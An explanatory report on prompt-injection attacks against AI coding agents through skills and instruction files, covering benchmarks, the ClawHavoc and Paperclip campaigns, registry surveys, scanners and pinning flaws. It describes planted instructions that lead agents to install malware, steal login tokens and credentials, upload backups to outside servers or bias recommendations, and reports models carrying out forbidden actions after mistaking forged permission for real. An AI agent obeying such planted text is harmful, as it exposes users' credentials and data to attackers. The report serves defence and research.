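Newer models aren't always safer in these tests. When the action was forbidden, *SKILL-INJECT* found a much lower attack success rate for GPT-5.2-Codex than for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but a higher rate for Gemini 3 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *INFUSE* (2026), a broader benchmark of indirect injection, reports attack success rates of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano.

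Models have probably become a good deal better at resisting injection through web pages and similar content, though the evidence comes mainly from their developers. For skills, independent tests show smaller and less consistent gains. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 by about three points in one run of SkillSafetyBench and about eight in the other. But neither *SKILL-INJECT* nor SkillSafetyBench tested Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or any later model, so the newest models could be much more resistant than these results suggest.

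A low success rate per session is also less reassuring for a skill than for a web page, because the skill stays installed. A planted step with an independent 2% chance of succeeding in each session would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 sessions (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

### A planted AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer

On 22 October 2026, the company Forever Security reported an attack of this kind on a real computer (Mynavi News, *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行*, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the firm's software stopped a customer's coding agent as it tried to install a malicious package called function-color. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working.

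TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that nobody knew how the file had got there, but the researchers assume a browser saved it from a compromised website. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but they don't treat a text file as a program.

Forever then reproduced the attack. Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute for the malware package. The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, which redirected the agent's traffic to their server and exposed the user's login token. Claude Code followed that file about 50% of the time. The two rates can't be used to compare the agents' vulnerability because the files contained different instructions.

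Both rates come from Forever's own tests, and the company has a commercial interest in the problem. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, the news site BleepingComputer confirmed only that a web page could place a harmless file in the folder.

AGENTS.md is a context file, so Codex loads it at the start of a session in any folder it trusts, but a malicious skill would still have to be selected. In both cases, the agent follows the file because harnesses are built to treat such files as instructions. Forever advises users not to start an agent in the Downloads folder, and to read any instruction file they didn't write before an agent loads it. Anyone who finds a planted file should replace their login token.

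NVIDIA's security team had staged a related attack on Codex, in which a compromised software library wrote the AGENTS.md file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* includes OpenAI's reply that the attack didn't add significant risk beyond that of the compromised library. That reply is fair when the attacker's code is already running, but it doesn't apply to Forever's reconstruction, in which a web page could deliver the file without first running a program on the computer.

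### Better training or authorisation outside the model

Forever's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. OpenAI takes a more optimistic view in its work on GPT-Red, which assumes that a model can learn to resist attacks if it is trained on enough of them.

The differences between agents partly support OpenAI's approach. On SkillSafetyBench, attacks succeeded about three times as often against Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini CLI as against Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, though the two agents completed almost the same share of tasks. Some mixture of training and harness design can evidently prevent many attacks without making the agent useless. Training also seems like the right remedy for instructions to destroy a user's files, since hardly any context could justify such instructions.

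Schmotz and colleagues conclude from *SKILL-INJECT* that neither larger models nor input filters will solve the problem. Their argument is strongest for cases like the backup. A model can't learn from training alone who owns a particular server. Someone has to supply that information in its context, and the model has to know that the information can be trusted. A real permission and a forged one are both text in the context window, and Opus 4.5 mistook one for the other.

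A model that accepted permission only from the system prompt would still be exposed to skill authors, because harnesses often put each skill's name and description there. Schmotz and colleagues tested three models with planted text in the description as well as in the instructions. The models carried out forbidden actions in 43.7% of runs on average, up from 26.1% with planted text in the instructions alone. A model would have to tell the company's policy apart from a skill's description in the same prompt. Opus 4.5's mistake may come from its training, because Anthropic had made it highly resistant to harmful requests in the system prompt. The other models had the same policies and still carried out many forbidden actions, so the models tested followed the policy unreliably at best.

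A program outside the model can enforce a policy more consistently than the model can. Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating skills as untrusted, giving each one only the access it needs, and requiring authorisation for actions with outside effects. With the altered migration skill, the harness could block backups to any server not on an approved list, however the model interpreted step 1. Anthropic already combines the two approaches, and successful browser attacks on Opus 5 fell to zero only with safeguards around the model. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

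Outside protections can also be too narrow. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had released three patches in six months for attacks through configuration files. A new attack avoided all three by using an ordinary README file.

Some malicious instructions can cause harm without any action that a program could easily recognise as forbidden. Of the 76 planted instructions that *SKILL-INJECT* sorts by type, 19 are meant to bias or manipulate the agent's output. For example, a skill could lead an agent to recommend one company's database over a better alternative without the agent opening a protected file or contacting an unapproved server. Preventing this depends on the model's judgement or on a person checking the recommendation.

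## Public skill registries and the attacks found there

In most of those experiments, researchers planted the malicious instructions themselves. Real attackers have also published malicious skills on registries, the public sites from which developers install skills. Security companies have reported thousands of them since January 2026. Estimates of their prevalence range from 0.16% to almost 19% of the skills examined.

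### From an author's folder to a developer's machine

Suppose the team behind the migration skill wants to share it. The team could upload the folder to ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. It could also use skills.sh, a registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel, which only lists the skill and leaves the folder in the team's own GitHub repository.

A developer then installs the skill with one command. In ClawHub's *virustotal* listing, the command names a publisher and a skill on ClawHub. Other sites relist skills from GitHub, and their commands name a repository. One such listing, Agent Skills Finder's *virustotal-automation* (2026), gives its skill a score of 68 out of 100 and shows 67,500 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks. The score measures the usefulness of the instructions, not their safety, and the stars presumably belong to the large collection that contains the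 skill.

A skill can be published without any person reading it first. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the major community marketplaces require no security review, although ClawHub has automatically scanned every published skill since February 2026. After that scan, only the developer installing the skill is in a position to read it before an agent follows it, and a single approval can cover everything the skill does later.

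When an author edits a repository listed on skills.sh, the next person to install the skill gets the new text, but the listing keeps the old name and install count. People who already have the skill keep their copy until they or their tools fetch a new one. This protects them if an update makes the skill harmful, but it also means a harmful skill stays on their machines after the registry removes it. A skill can also have the agent download something each time it runs, which lets the author change what happens on a developer's machine without editing the skill.

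### Skills compared with npm and PyPI packages

npm and PyPI are the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. They don't require a person to review a package before publication either, and attackers have long used them to spread malware under names that resemble popular packages. Much of this has simply moved to skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that most were conventional malware delivered in a new way, by a few large campaigns.

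A skill can do harm without containing any harmful code. *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), a report by the Google-owned malware-scanning service VirusTotal, covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service by October. Of the 6,637 that VirusTotal judged malicious, 62% contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in plain language, which leave a conventional virus scanner little to detect.

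Packages on npm and PyPI are also harder to change after publication than skills on skills.sh. An author can release a new version of a package but can't replace the contents of an old one, so a project that asks for version 1.4 keeps getting the same files. A skills.sh listing points to a repository that its owner can edit at any time.

OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, an earlier way to extend a language model, were much more restricted than skills. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, each plugin passed automatic and human checks, declared its operations in advance and ran on its provider's servers instead of on the user's machine. But writing plugins took programming expertise, few developers wrote them, and OpenAI shut the system down in April 2024. Anyone who can write clear instructions can publish a skill, which helps explain both the growth of the registries and their problems.

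### How many skills there are

According to Han, Zhang and colleagues, skills.sh listed more than 90,000 skills in early 2026 and more than 1.55 million in September. ClawHub is smaller but grew at a faster rate. It had 2,857 skills when the security company Koi audited it around the start of February, and more than 10,700 by 16 February, according to an update to Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026). The dataset behind *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), published in June, contains 67,453 skills.

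SkillsMP, a site that collects SKILL.md files, reported more than 2.27 million of them. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that totals differ between sites because the sites collect and combine skills differently.

None of these totals is a count of distinct skills that people use. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of two marketplaces, collected about 42,400 listings in December 2025, of which 7,353 led to deleted repositories. After the survey also excluded exact copies, near-empty files and skills not written in English, 31,132 were left, a drop of more than a quarter.

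Attackers also inflate the totals. Koi's list of malicious skills includes dozens of names that differ only in a few random letters at the end. Many projects also copy skills into their own repositories, and each copy creates another SKILL.md file for a site like SkillsMP to collect.

### What the surveys found

Surveys of published skills flag some for careless mistakes, such as a password the author forgot to remove, and others for deliberate attacks, such as stealing the user's passwords. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) found that many of the first 3,016 OpenClaw skills it analysed were dangerous only because of careless programming, while others were malicious by design.

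*Agent Skills in the Wild* looked for vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that could cause harm whether or not the skill's author intended it. An automated analysis, partly done by a language model, found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills and a high-severity one in 5.2%. Li, Wu and colleagues report the 26.1% as a share of 42,447 skills, but that was the number collected before filtering.

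In February, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, with an average of four vulnerabilities each.

The security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh. According to its *Technical Report* (2026), 13.4% had at least one critical issue, and 76 contained confirmed malicious payloads. At least eight of the 76 were still on ClawHub when the report was published. In total, 1,467 skills had a security issue of any kind, although Snyk's blog post (2026) describes them in its headline as "1467 Malicious Payloads".

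*MalSkills* (2026) covers about 150,000 skills in seven registries. An automated tool flagged 620 of them. Two researchers read each flagged skill, with a third settling disagreements, and confirmed 400. Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran their own scan of ClawHub, followed by test runs and a manual audit.

*Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the largest survey, run by the antivirus company ESET.

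| Survey | Skills examined | Flagged | Judged malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | no separate count | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 1,467 (36.8%) | 76 (1.9%) |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | no separate count | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 620 (0.4%) | 400 (0.27%) |
| ESET, May | almost 900,000 | over 25,000 (about 2.8%) | over 3,000 (about 0.3%) |
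| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | 66,157 | no separate count | 627 (0.9%) |
| VirusTotal, October | 35,878 | no separate count | 6,637 (18.5%) |

Koi, Snyk, ESET and VirusTotal all sell security products or services, so alarming figures are good for their business. This incentive can't fully explain the differences in reported rates, because ESET's rate is among the lowest.

Which skills each study counted probably matters more. VirusTotal counted skills submitted to a malware scanner, which are unlikely to be typical of what developers install. Koi audited ClawHub during an attack. Rates can also change quickly. In March, ESET judged about 600 of 60,000 skills malicious, or 1%. By May, the number of malicious skills had grown fivefold and the number scanned fifteenfold, so the rate had fallen to about 0.3%.

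An unchecked scanner's flag is weak evidence of an attack. Only about 5% of the skills that Snyk flagged turned out to be malicious. Even in *MalSkills*, whose tool looked specifically for malicious behaviour, the share was 65%. *ClawHub Security Signals* studies how scanners disagree about the same skills and does not estimate how many skills are malicious.

The confirmed counts can also be too low. Researchers usually confirm only what a scanner has flagged, and a survey can't examine skills that a registry has deleted. *Agent Skills in the Wild* warns that malicious skills were probably overrepresented among the deleted repositories.

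Even a perfect count of malicious listings would be a poor measure of a developer's risk, which depends on how many people install each one. One publisher accounted for 314 of the first 3,016 or so skills that VirusTotal analysed. The campaign on skills.sh in July 2026 needed only about six popular listings, too few to affect any of these percentages.

### ClawHavoc on ClawHub

Koi's audit of ClawHub found 341 malicious skills. Of these, 335 used nearly identical tactics, and Koi named this campaign ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw bot called Alex helped with the audit and narrates Koi's report, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov validated each finding.

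Koi counts 111 fake skills for cryptocurrency wallets, 57 for YouTube, 51 for finance and social media, and 29 whose names imitated ClawHub's own. Most of the fake skills were not programming tools. (Koi's categories add up to 345, so a few of these counts must be slightly off.) The documentation looked professional but told users to download and run another program before using the skill. That program was malware that stole passwords, keys and other private data.

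Even an agent that resisted every malicious instruction would offer limited protection here, because the documentation was partly aimed at people, who could run the download by hand without involving the agent. Conventional scanning of the skill itself also did little. When VirusTotal checked one of these skills, none of its antivirus engines flagged the file, because the malware was on another site.

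Published counts of the February attacks differ. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. VirusTotal counted 314 skills from one publisher, which seem to be largely the same as the 335 Koi counted, since both reports list the same two malware files. Li, Wu and colleagues cite at least 1,184 "compromised" skills. The investigators mainly describe fake skills that the attackers published themselves, although "compromised" suggests that the attackers took over other people's skills.

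Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The estimate is from early February and shouldn't be taken as a rate for skills in general.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, including some for coding agents and some disguised as security scanners. This was more than double its earlier count, but the proportion of ClawHub's skills that were malicious had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7% because the registry had grown even faster.

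### The credential theft on skills.sh

The campaign on skills.sh targeted software developers much more directly. The main account is Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. Zenity sells security products for AI agents, but its report includes dates and file records that others can check.

On 2 July 2026, the attacker copied all the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a GitHub name that closely resembled the original. The copy included Paperclip's genuine skills, which appeared on skills.sh by 5 July. They were still harmless, and they began to collect installs.

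On 11 July, the attacker changed the skills' setup guide. An agent that followed the new version would download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for login keys, cloud passwords and other credentials, then sent what it found to the attacker. The main SKILL.md files still described ordinary tasks and directed the agent to the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so a developer who read only those files would have missed the harmful step.

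The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI. Other researchers spotted the first within two hours and the second within one, although PyPI recorded some downloads of both until 26 July. The altered skills were on the skills.sh trending list the day they changed, and were still there when Zenity noticed them three weeks later, on 1 August.

This comparison covers only one attacker, so it doesn't prove that PyPI is always faster. The packages were probably easier to catch because they contained the program that stole the credentials, whereas the skills contained only an instruction to fetch it. PyPI also has an established group of companies and volunteers watching for malware.

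### What 1.7 million installs means

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* put this number in its headline. Zenity says it doesn't know how many people were affected, and there are good reasons to think the number was far smaller than 1.7 million.

The total adds up the installs of several skills from the same repository. On 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six together had 46,600, so each must have had nearly the same number. People were apparently installing the whole set at once, which added six to the total each time. Dividing 1.7 million by six gives about 283,000 installs of the set, which fits Zenity's observation that individual skills showed counts near 300,000.

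Even the 283,000 figure counts installs rather than people, because the counter doesn't identify users. An automated system that installs the skills afresh for every job could add to it many times a day. One skill already showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the attacker created the repository. That is surprisingly many for an unknown copy, and automated installs might explain it. The attacker could also have inflated the count, though Zenity doesn't claim this.

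Installing the skills also didn't necessarily lead to theft. Some people installed them before 11 July, while the setup guide was still harmless, and others may never have asked their agent to set up Paperclip. Zenity advises treating any machine that ran the malicious program as compromised. Anyone else who installed the skills has reason to investigate.

Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. That stopped new installs from those pages, but TechRadar notes that developers had to manually delete the copies already on their machines. Copies could also remain in other repositories and on sites that relist skills.

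Deleting a malicious skill's folder may not undo the damage. Any key the skill stole keeps working until its owner replaces it, and the skill may have changed other files while it was installed. The second part of VirusTotal's series describes a skill that writes reminders into the instruction files an OpenClaw agent loads in every session. Those lines can remain after the user deletes the skill.

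### What the registries changed

ClawHub made the larger changes after the February attacks. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), it began checking every published skill with VirusTotal, which uses a language model to assess what the skill does. ClawHub blocks skills judged malicious and puts a warning on suspicious ones. It scans all active skills again each day, which gives it a chance to catch a skill that was harmless when it was published. Users can also report skills.

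OpenClaw acknowledged that VirusTotal scanning would not be enough, warning that harmful instructions in ordinary language won't match a virus signature, according to iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal*. The project also appointed a lead security adviser and promised a public threat model and a formal process for reporting problems. By June, ClawHub was combining VirusTotal's results with those from two other kinds of scanner.

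In February, a GitHub repository was still serving malicious skills after OpenSourceMalware's team had raised the problem with OpenClaw several times, according to the team's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight*.

skills.sh had added three outside scanners by the time of *MalSkills*, which dates from March. The researchers nevertheless found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on ClawHub, skills.sh and a third registry that also claims to check its skills, though the platforms had not yet confirmed them. The July campaign also got past whatever checks skills.sh was running. Zenity's report credits Vercel with a quick removal and with allowing independent research on the registry, but it describes no new check for skills whose contents change after they are listed.

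## Checking a skill before it is installed

The altered Paperclip skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks despite the registry's scanners, so a company that installs public skills has reason to check them itself. It can have someone read the skill, run one of several kinds of scanner, or test the skill in a sandbox, an environment that enforces limits on what the agent can reach.

| Check | What it examines | What it produces | What it can miss |
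| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human reading | The instructions, and the scripts if the reader opens them | A judgement with reasons | Harm that depends on several files together |
| Pattern rules | Text and code that match a list of suspicious patterns | Findings with a severity, often reduced to block or allow | Harm that no rule describes, and the legitimate reason for a match |
| Review by a language model | The readable files, pasted into a prompt | A verdict with an explanation | Whatever that particular model overlooks |
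| Program analysis | The operations in the instructions and scripts, and the data that passes between them | A traced path, such as from a private file to an outside server | Values and files that exist only once the skill is running |
| Trial run | An agent's actions while it uses the skill | A record of commands, file changes and network traffic | Any step the agent doesn't take during that run |

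### Readers, rules and models

Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe a malicious PowerPoint skill that a careful person might approve. As in Schmotz and colleagues' demonstration, it requires the agent to run a backup script on the finished presentation. That instruction looks routine, and the script uploads whatever file it receives to a fixed server, as plenty of honest scripts do. A reader has to connect the two to realise that the skill sends the user's presentation to a stranger. (The server's address contains the name of SkillJect, a research benchmark of malicious skills, so this one may have begun as a test case.)

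Reading skills before installing them is practical if there are only a handful. A public skill of average length has about 1,500 words, which take six or seven minutes to read carefully, not counting any scripts, and few people will reread a skill after every update.

Scanners are faster. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys nine of them. Five use only fixed rules, one relies entirely on a language model, and three combine the two. Some rules search for text such as the path to a user's login keys. Others parse the scripts, and one scanner compares what the code can do with the permissions the skill declares. Linters for honest mistakes work in much the same way. Fixed rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, but a rule against uploading files would also flag legitimate upload scripts.

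A language model can consider a skill's purpose, but the verdict depends heavily on which model is used. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a scanner called AI-Infra-Guard caught 94.0% of malicious skills when it used GPT-5.4 and 61.5% when it used GPT-OSS-120B. Text that an attacker wrote in the skill may also influence the model's verdict.

### Program analysis with SCS

Zhao and colleagues built the Supply-Chain Scanner for Agent Skills (SCS) to follow data from the instructions into the scripts. It works as follows:

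1. SCS splits SKILL.md into separate steps at its headings, list items and code blocks.
2. A language model translates each step into simple operations from a fixed list, such as reading a file, running a script or sending data over the network. A step with no bearing on security, such as advice on formatting, produces nothing.
3. Ordinary software checks the translation. It rejects operations that aren't on the list and references to results that don't exist yet, and sends the faulty lines back to the model. SCS also restores links the model has lost, for instance when one step uses a file that an earlier step read.
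4. SCS parses the bundled Python, JavaScript and shell scripts and joins them to the translated instructions in a single graph of operations and data.
5. It labels each piece of data with a level of trust, a level of sensitivity and the operations that produced it. When a step combines two pieces, the result takes the lower trust, the higher sensitivity and the operations of both.
6. Fixed rules look for dangerous combinations of data and operations.

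For the altered migration skill, which also sends its backup to an outside server, the translation might look like this:

```
v1 = read_file("backups/staging.sql")
http_post("outside server", v1)
```

One of the rules is:

sensitivity of the data ≥ "sensitive" and the operation sends it over the network → possible data theft

If SCS rates the backup as sensitive, the second line triggers an alarm. But SCS bases this rating partly on file paths, so it might miss a database copy with an uninformative name. The rule as described also doesn't check who owns the server, so a company-approved backup could trigger the alarm.

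A language model makes the final judgement only when an instruction seems to tell the agent to ignore its own rules. The model decides whether the text is a real command or something else, such as a quotation in a warning.

Zhao and colleagues tested SCS on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, which they had verified by hand. Averaged over five language models, SCS caught 95.2% of the malicious skills, and 80.2% of the skills it flagged were malicious. It classified 85.6% of all the skills correctly, which implies that it flagged about 24% of the harmless ones. It flagged 12% of the harmless skills with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also caught the fewest malicious ones (89.7%), and 29% with GPT-5.4.

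They ran seven other scanners on the same skills. The last column here follows from the published accuracy and detection rates:

| Scanner | Uses a language model | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCS | Yes, mainly to translate | 95.2% | 24% |
| MalSkills | Yes | 93.7% | 60% |
| SkillFortify | No | 91.5% | 68% |
| Skill-Scanner | Yes | 89.7% | 53% |
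| SkillSpector | Yes | 88.2% | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Yes | 84.3% | 18% |
| SkillLeakBench | No | 47.0% | 16% |
| MASB | Yes | 36.1% | 19% |

The PowerPoint skill shows the advantage of analysing prose and code together. Both scanners without a language model classified it as harmless. MalSkills, Skill-Scanner and MASB either missed it or gave different results depending on the model. AI-Infra-Guard and SkillSpector detected it, but their reports included some wrong or irrelevant evidence. SCS identified the actual path from the presentation to the server.

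These results come from SCS's own developers, and the harmless skills in the test were probably harder to recognize as harmless than most. MalSkills flagged 60% of them, but only 0.4% of about 150,000 public skills in its own survey. SCS also wrongly flagged a smaller share of harmless skills outside the test. On ClawHub, it flagged 2,473 of 66,157 skills, including the 627 that Zhao and colleagues confirmed as malicious. Even if all the other flags were mistakes, SCS wrongly flagged only 2.8% of the harmless skills there. Some of the test's harmless skills were among ClawHub's most installed, and popular skills may do more things that look suspicious.

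The translation is another source of error. It was fully correct for 92.5% to 94.5% of 400 steps sampled from real skills, depending on the model. If 94% of steps are translated correctly and errors are independent, a 20-step skill has about a 70% chance of containing at least one translation error (1 − 0.94²⁰), though many of these errors won't affect the verdict.

### Trial runs with SkillDetonate

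SCS has to predict what a skill will do. Ji and colleagues built SkillDetonate, which instead gives the skill to an agent in a sandbox and monitors what happens.

The sandbox exposes no real secrets. When the agent or a script opens a file that could contain a secret, such as a login key, the system returns a marker like `#data1` instead of the contents. It then tracks the marker through other files, other programs and the agent's own context. SkillDetonate reports a violation if marked data goes to an address that isn't on an approved list, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or installs a program from an untrusted source. It bases its verdict on these events, so an agent's claim that it made an ordinary backup doesn't change the result.

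The markers mainly prevent false alarms. Without them, SkillDetonate caught almost as many attacks, but it flagged 16% of harmless skills instead of 2%, because it could no longer distinguish a skill that only opened a private file from one that sent it elsewhere.

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on synthetic attacks from SkillJect, in their original form and in two disguised forms. SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of the 450 malicious samples and wrongly flagged three of the 150 harmless ones (2%). With so few false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 6%, and the samples include several versions of the same skills, which adds further uncertainty. The harmless samples also came from the benchmark, and popular public skills might trigger more alarms.

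The detection rate on real malicious skills was 87.3%. Ji and colleagues tested 622 of the 703 skills in MalSkillBench, leaving out those whose harmful effect they couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. In most of the misses, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out. Other missed skills needed a server that had gone offline or an account that the sandbox didn't have, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit.

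The altered migration skill could escape detection this way. The sandbox has no staging database, so `backup.sh` would report an error and the agent would stop, as step 1 instructs, before sending anything.

A trial can also miss a malicious skill because the agent refuses its instructions, while a more compliant agent on a developer's machine may obey them. Ji and colleagues suggest training a special agent to follow every branch of a skill. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which describes another system that uses trial runs, also counts actions that the sandbox blocked as evidence, since a failed attempt can still reveal what a skill is for. It warns that one run without malicious behaviour is not enough to call a skill harmless.

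A scanner that never runs the skill can do better on familiar attacks. Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of the same 622 skills in their original form, while SkillDetonate caught 87.6%, perhaps because Cisco's developers already knew of these campaigns when they wrote the rules. But scanners that judge a skill by its visible contents can be evaded, and Cisco's detection rate fell to about 10% on disguised versions of the same skills.

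Running both checks makes sense, though trial runs are slow. SkillDetonate took an average of 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner. At that speed, one machine would need about 117 days to run all 66,157 ClawHub skills. Researchers have usually saved time by running only the skills a scan had already flagged. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), the survey in *Do Not Mention This to the User* ran only 4,287 of its skills, or 4.4%, so any skill its scan had wrongly cleared was never run. *Beyond Maliciousness* instead selected its sample without using any earlier warning signs.

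All these checks usually take one skill at a time, and skills that are harmless alone can do harm together.

### How many alarms are real

A false-positive rate of 2% sounds low, but most public skills are harmless, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose a company checks 10,000 skills, of which 1% are malicious, roughly the share that Zhao and colleagues found on ClawHub. Its detector catches 87% of malicious skills and flags 2% of harmless ones, like SkillDetonate. It will catch 87 of the 100 malicious skills and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Of the 285 alarms, 31% are real. The general formula is:

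share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of skills that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. The answer depends heavily on p. With the same detector and the shares of malicious skills from three earlier surveys, 10,000 skills would produce these alarms:

| Survey | Share malicious | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
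| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 0.16% | 14 | 200 | 7% |
| Snyk | 1.9% | 165 | 196 | 46% |
| Koi, during the ClawHavoc campaign | 11.9% | 1,035 | 176 | 85% |

The share of alarms that are real also depends on the false-positive rate, f, which Ji and colleagues measured only roughly. If 1% of skills are malicious, that share would be 69% when f is 0.4% and 13% when f is 6%.

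SCS's results show the effect. On the test set, where half the skills were malicious, about 80% of its alarms were correct. On ClawHub, where about 1% of skills were malicious, Zhao and colleagues could confirm only 25% of its alarms.

A company that blocked every flagged skill would therefore block mostly harmless ones. A clean result is more informative. In the 1% example, the detector clears 9,715 skills, of which 13 are malicious, so a cleared skill has about a 0.13% chance of being malicious, down from 1%. That risk may be acceptable for a skill that formats slides, but a company would probably want more assurance for one that accesses its production database.

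### Summaries of what a skill touches

Someone has to examine those 285 flagged skills, and it would help to know what each one does without reading every line. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Skill Text to Skill Structure*, propose a structured summary called the scheduling-structural-logical representation. It separates three things that SKILL.md usually mixes together: when to use the skill, how its work is organised, and which actions and resources it involves. For the migration skill, a shortened version might be:

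| Layer | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Scheduling | Use for changes to the database schema. Needs the migration tool and access to staging. |
| Structural | Back up → generate → test → apply to staging → ask for approval. If a migration fails halfway, go to the rollback notes. |
| Logical | Run `backup.sh` on the staging database. Write a migration file. Run the tests. Change the staging database. |

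A model first extracts the scheduling record, then divides the work into phases and breaks each phase into single actions. For each action, it chooses a type from a fixed list and records the action's effects and the resources involved. The model may include only what the source supports. Software then checks that the result is complete and that its parts refer to one another correctly. If either check fails, the model tries again.

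With such a summary, a reviewer could quickly see that a skill for formatting slides also sends files over the network. The summary also makes two versions of a skill easier to compare, because a new network action would stand out even if the author had rewritten the surrounding text.

Liang and colleagues had a language model rate skills for six kinds of risk. Its macro F1 (the average F1 score across categories) was 0.409 when it was given only SKILL.md and 0.509 when it was also given the summary. That is a useful improvement, though the model still made many mistakes. The experiment didn't measure whether the summary helped human reviewers work faster or catch more risks.

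The summaries can also be wrong. In an audit of 100 skills, people judged 83% of the summaries to be supported by the source, so a reviewer should treat a summary as a guide to the files, not a replacement for them. A summary also covers only what its source states. If SKILL.md says to run `backup.sh` and the upload command appears only in that script, a summary of SKILL.md would list an ordinary backup.

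### Pinning and signatures

An approval applies only to the files the reviewer saw. To keep using those files, a team can pin the skill to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of a repository. Git calculates the hash from the snapshot's contents, so if the author changes a single word, the new version has a different hash. A developer who had pinned the Paperclip skills before 11 July would have kept the harmless setup guide.

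Pinning also blocks fixes, and each new version needs a fresh review. The reviewer can often start with the changed lines, but even a small change can contain the whole attack, as the altered backup step did.

A digital signature lets a user confirm that a release came from the holder of a particular key, or from a particular build system, and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the signer is honest or that the contents are safe. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes an example from ordinary software. If a package's maintainer had renamed or deleted a GitHub repository, someone else could claim the old name and publish a new version of the package with a valid signed record of how it was built. The record would accurately identify the attacker's repository, but that would help only users who checked it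 and knew which repository to expect. GitHub has since changed how npm authorises such releases.

On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI pinned plugins. The tools requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. According to AIR's report on the flaw, *Plugin4Shell*, an attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned. Background updates could then install that code without any action by the user. AIR sells a competing plugin marketplace, but the developers' patches support its central finding.

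The remedy is a simple check, described in Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026): the agent compares the files it received with the pin and stops if they don't match. The check has to happen on the user's machine, so a marketplace can't fully fix the problem. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that version 2.1.179 of Claude Code and version 0.146.0 of Codex contain the fix. Copilot still had none when AIR disclosed the flaw. GitHub replied that its own site blocks the technique, but according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. Google had deprecated Gemini CLI and advised its users to move to a newer product, Antigravity.

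Even a pin that works covers only the files in the snapshot. Suppose a reviewer approves a version of the migration skill with this step:

```markdown
2. Follow the current checklist on the migration tool's website.
```

If a skill contains an instruction to follow a checklist on a web page, the commit hash covers the instruction but not the page. Whoever controls the page can later change the checklist, and the agent will receive the new version even though the skill's hash and signature are still valid. A script that installs the newest version of a package has the same weakness.

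The team could copy the checklist into the skill's `references` folder and specify an exact version of each package. The reviewer would then see the text the agent will follow, although the team would have to update its copy when the tool changes. A stricter company could reject any skill that fetches instructions from elsewhere.

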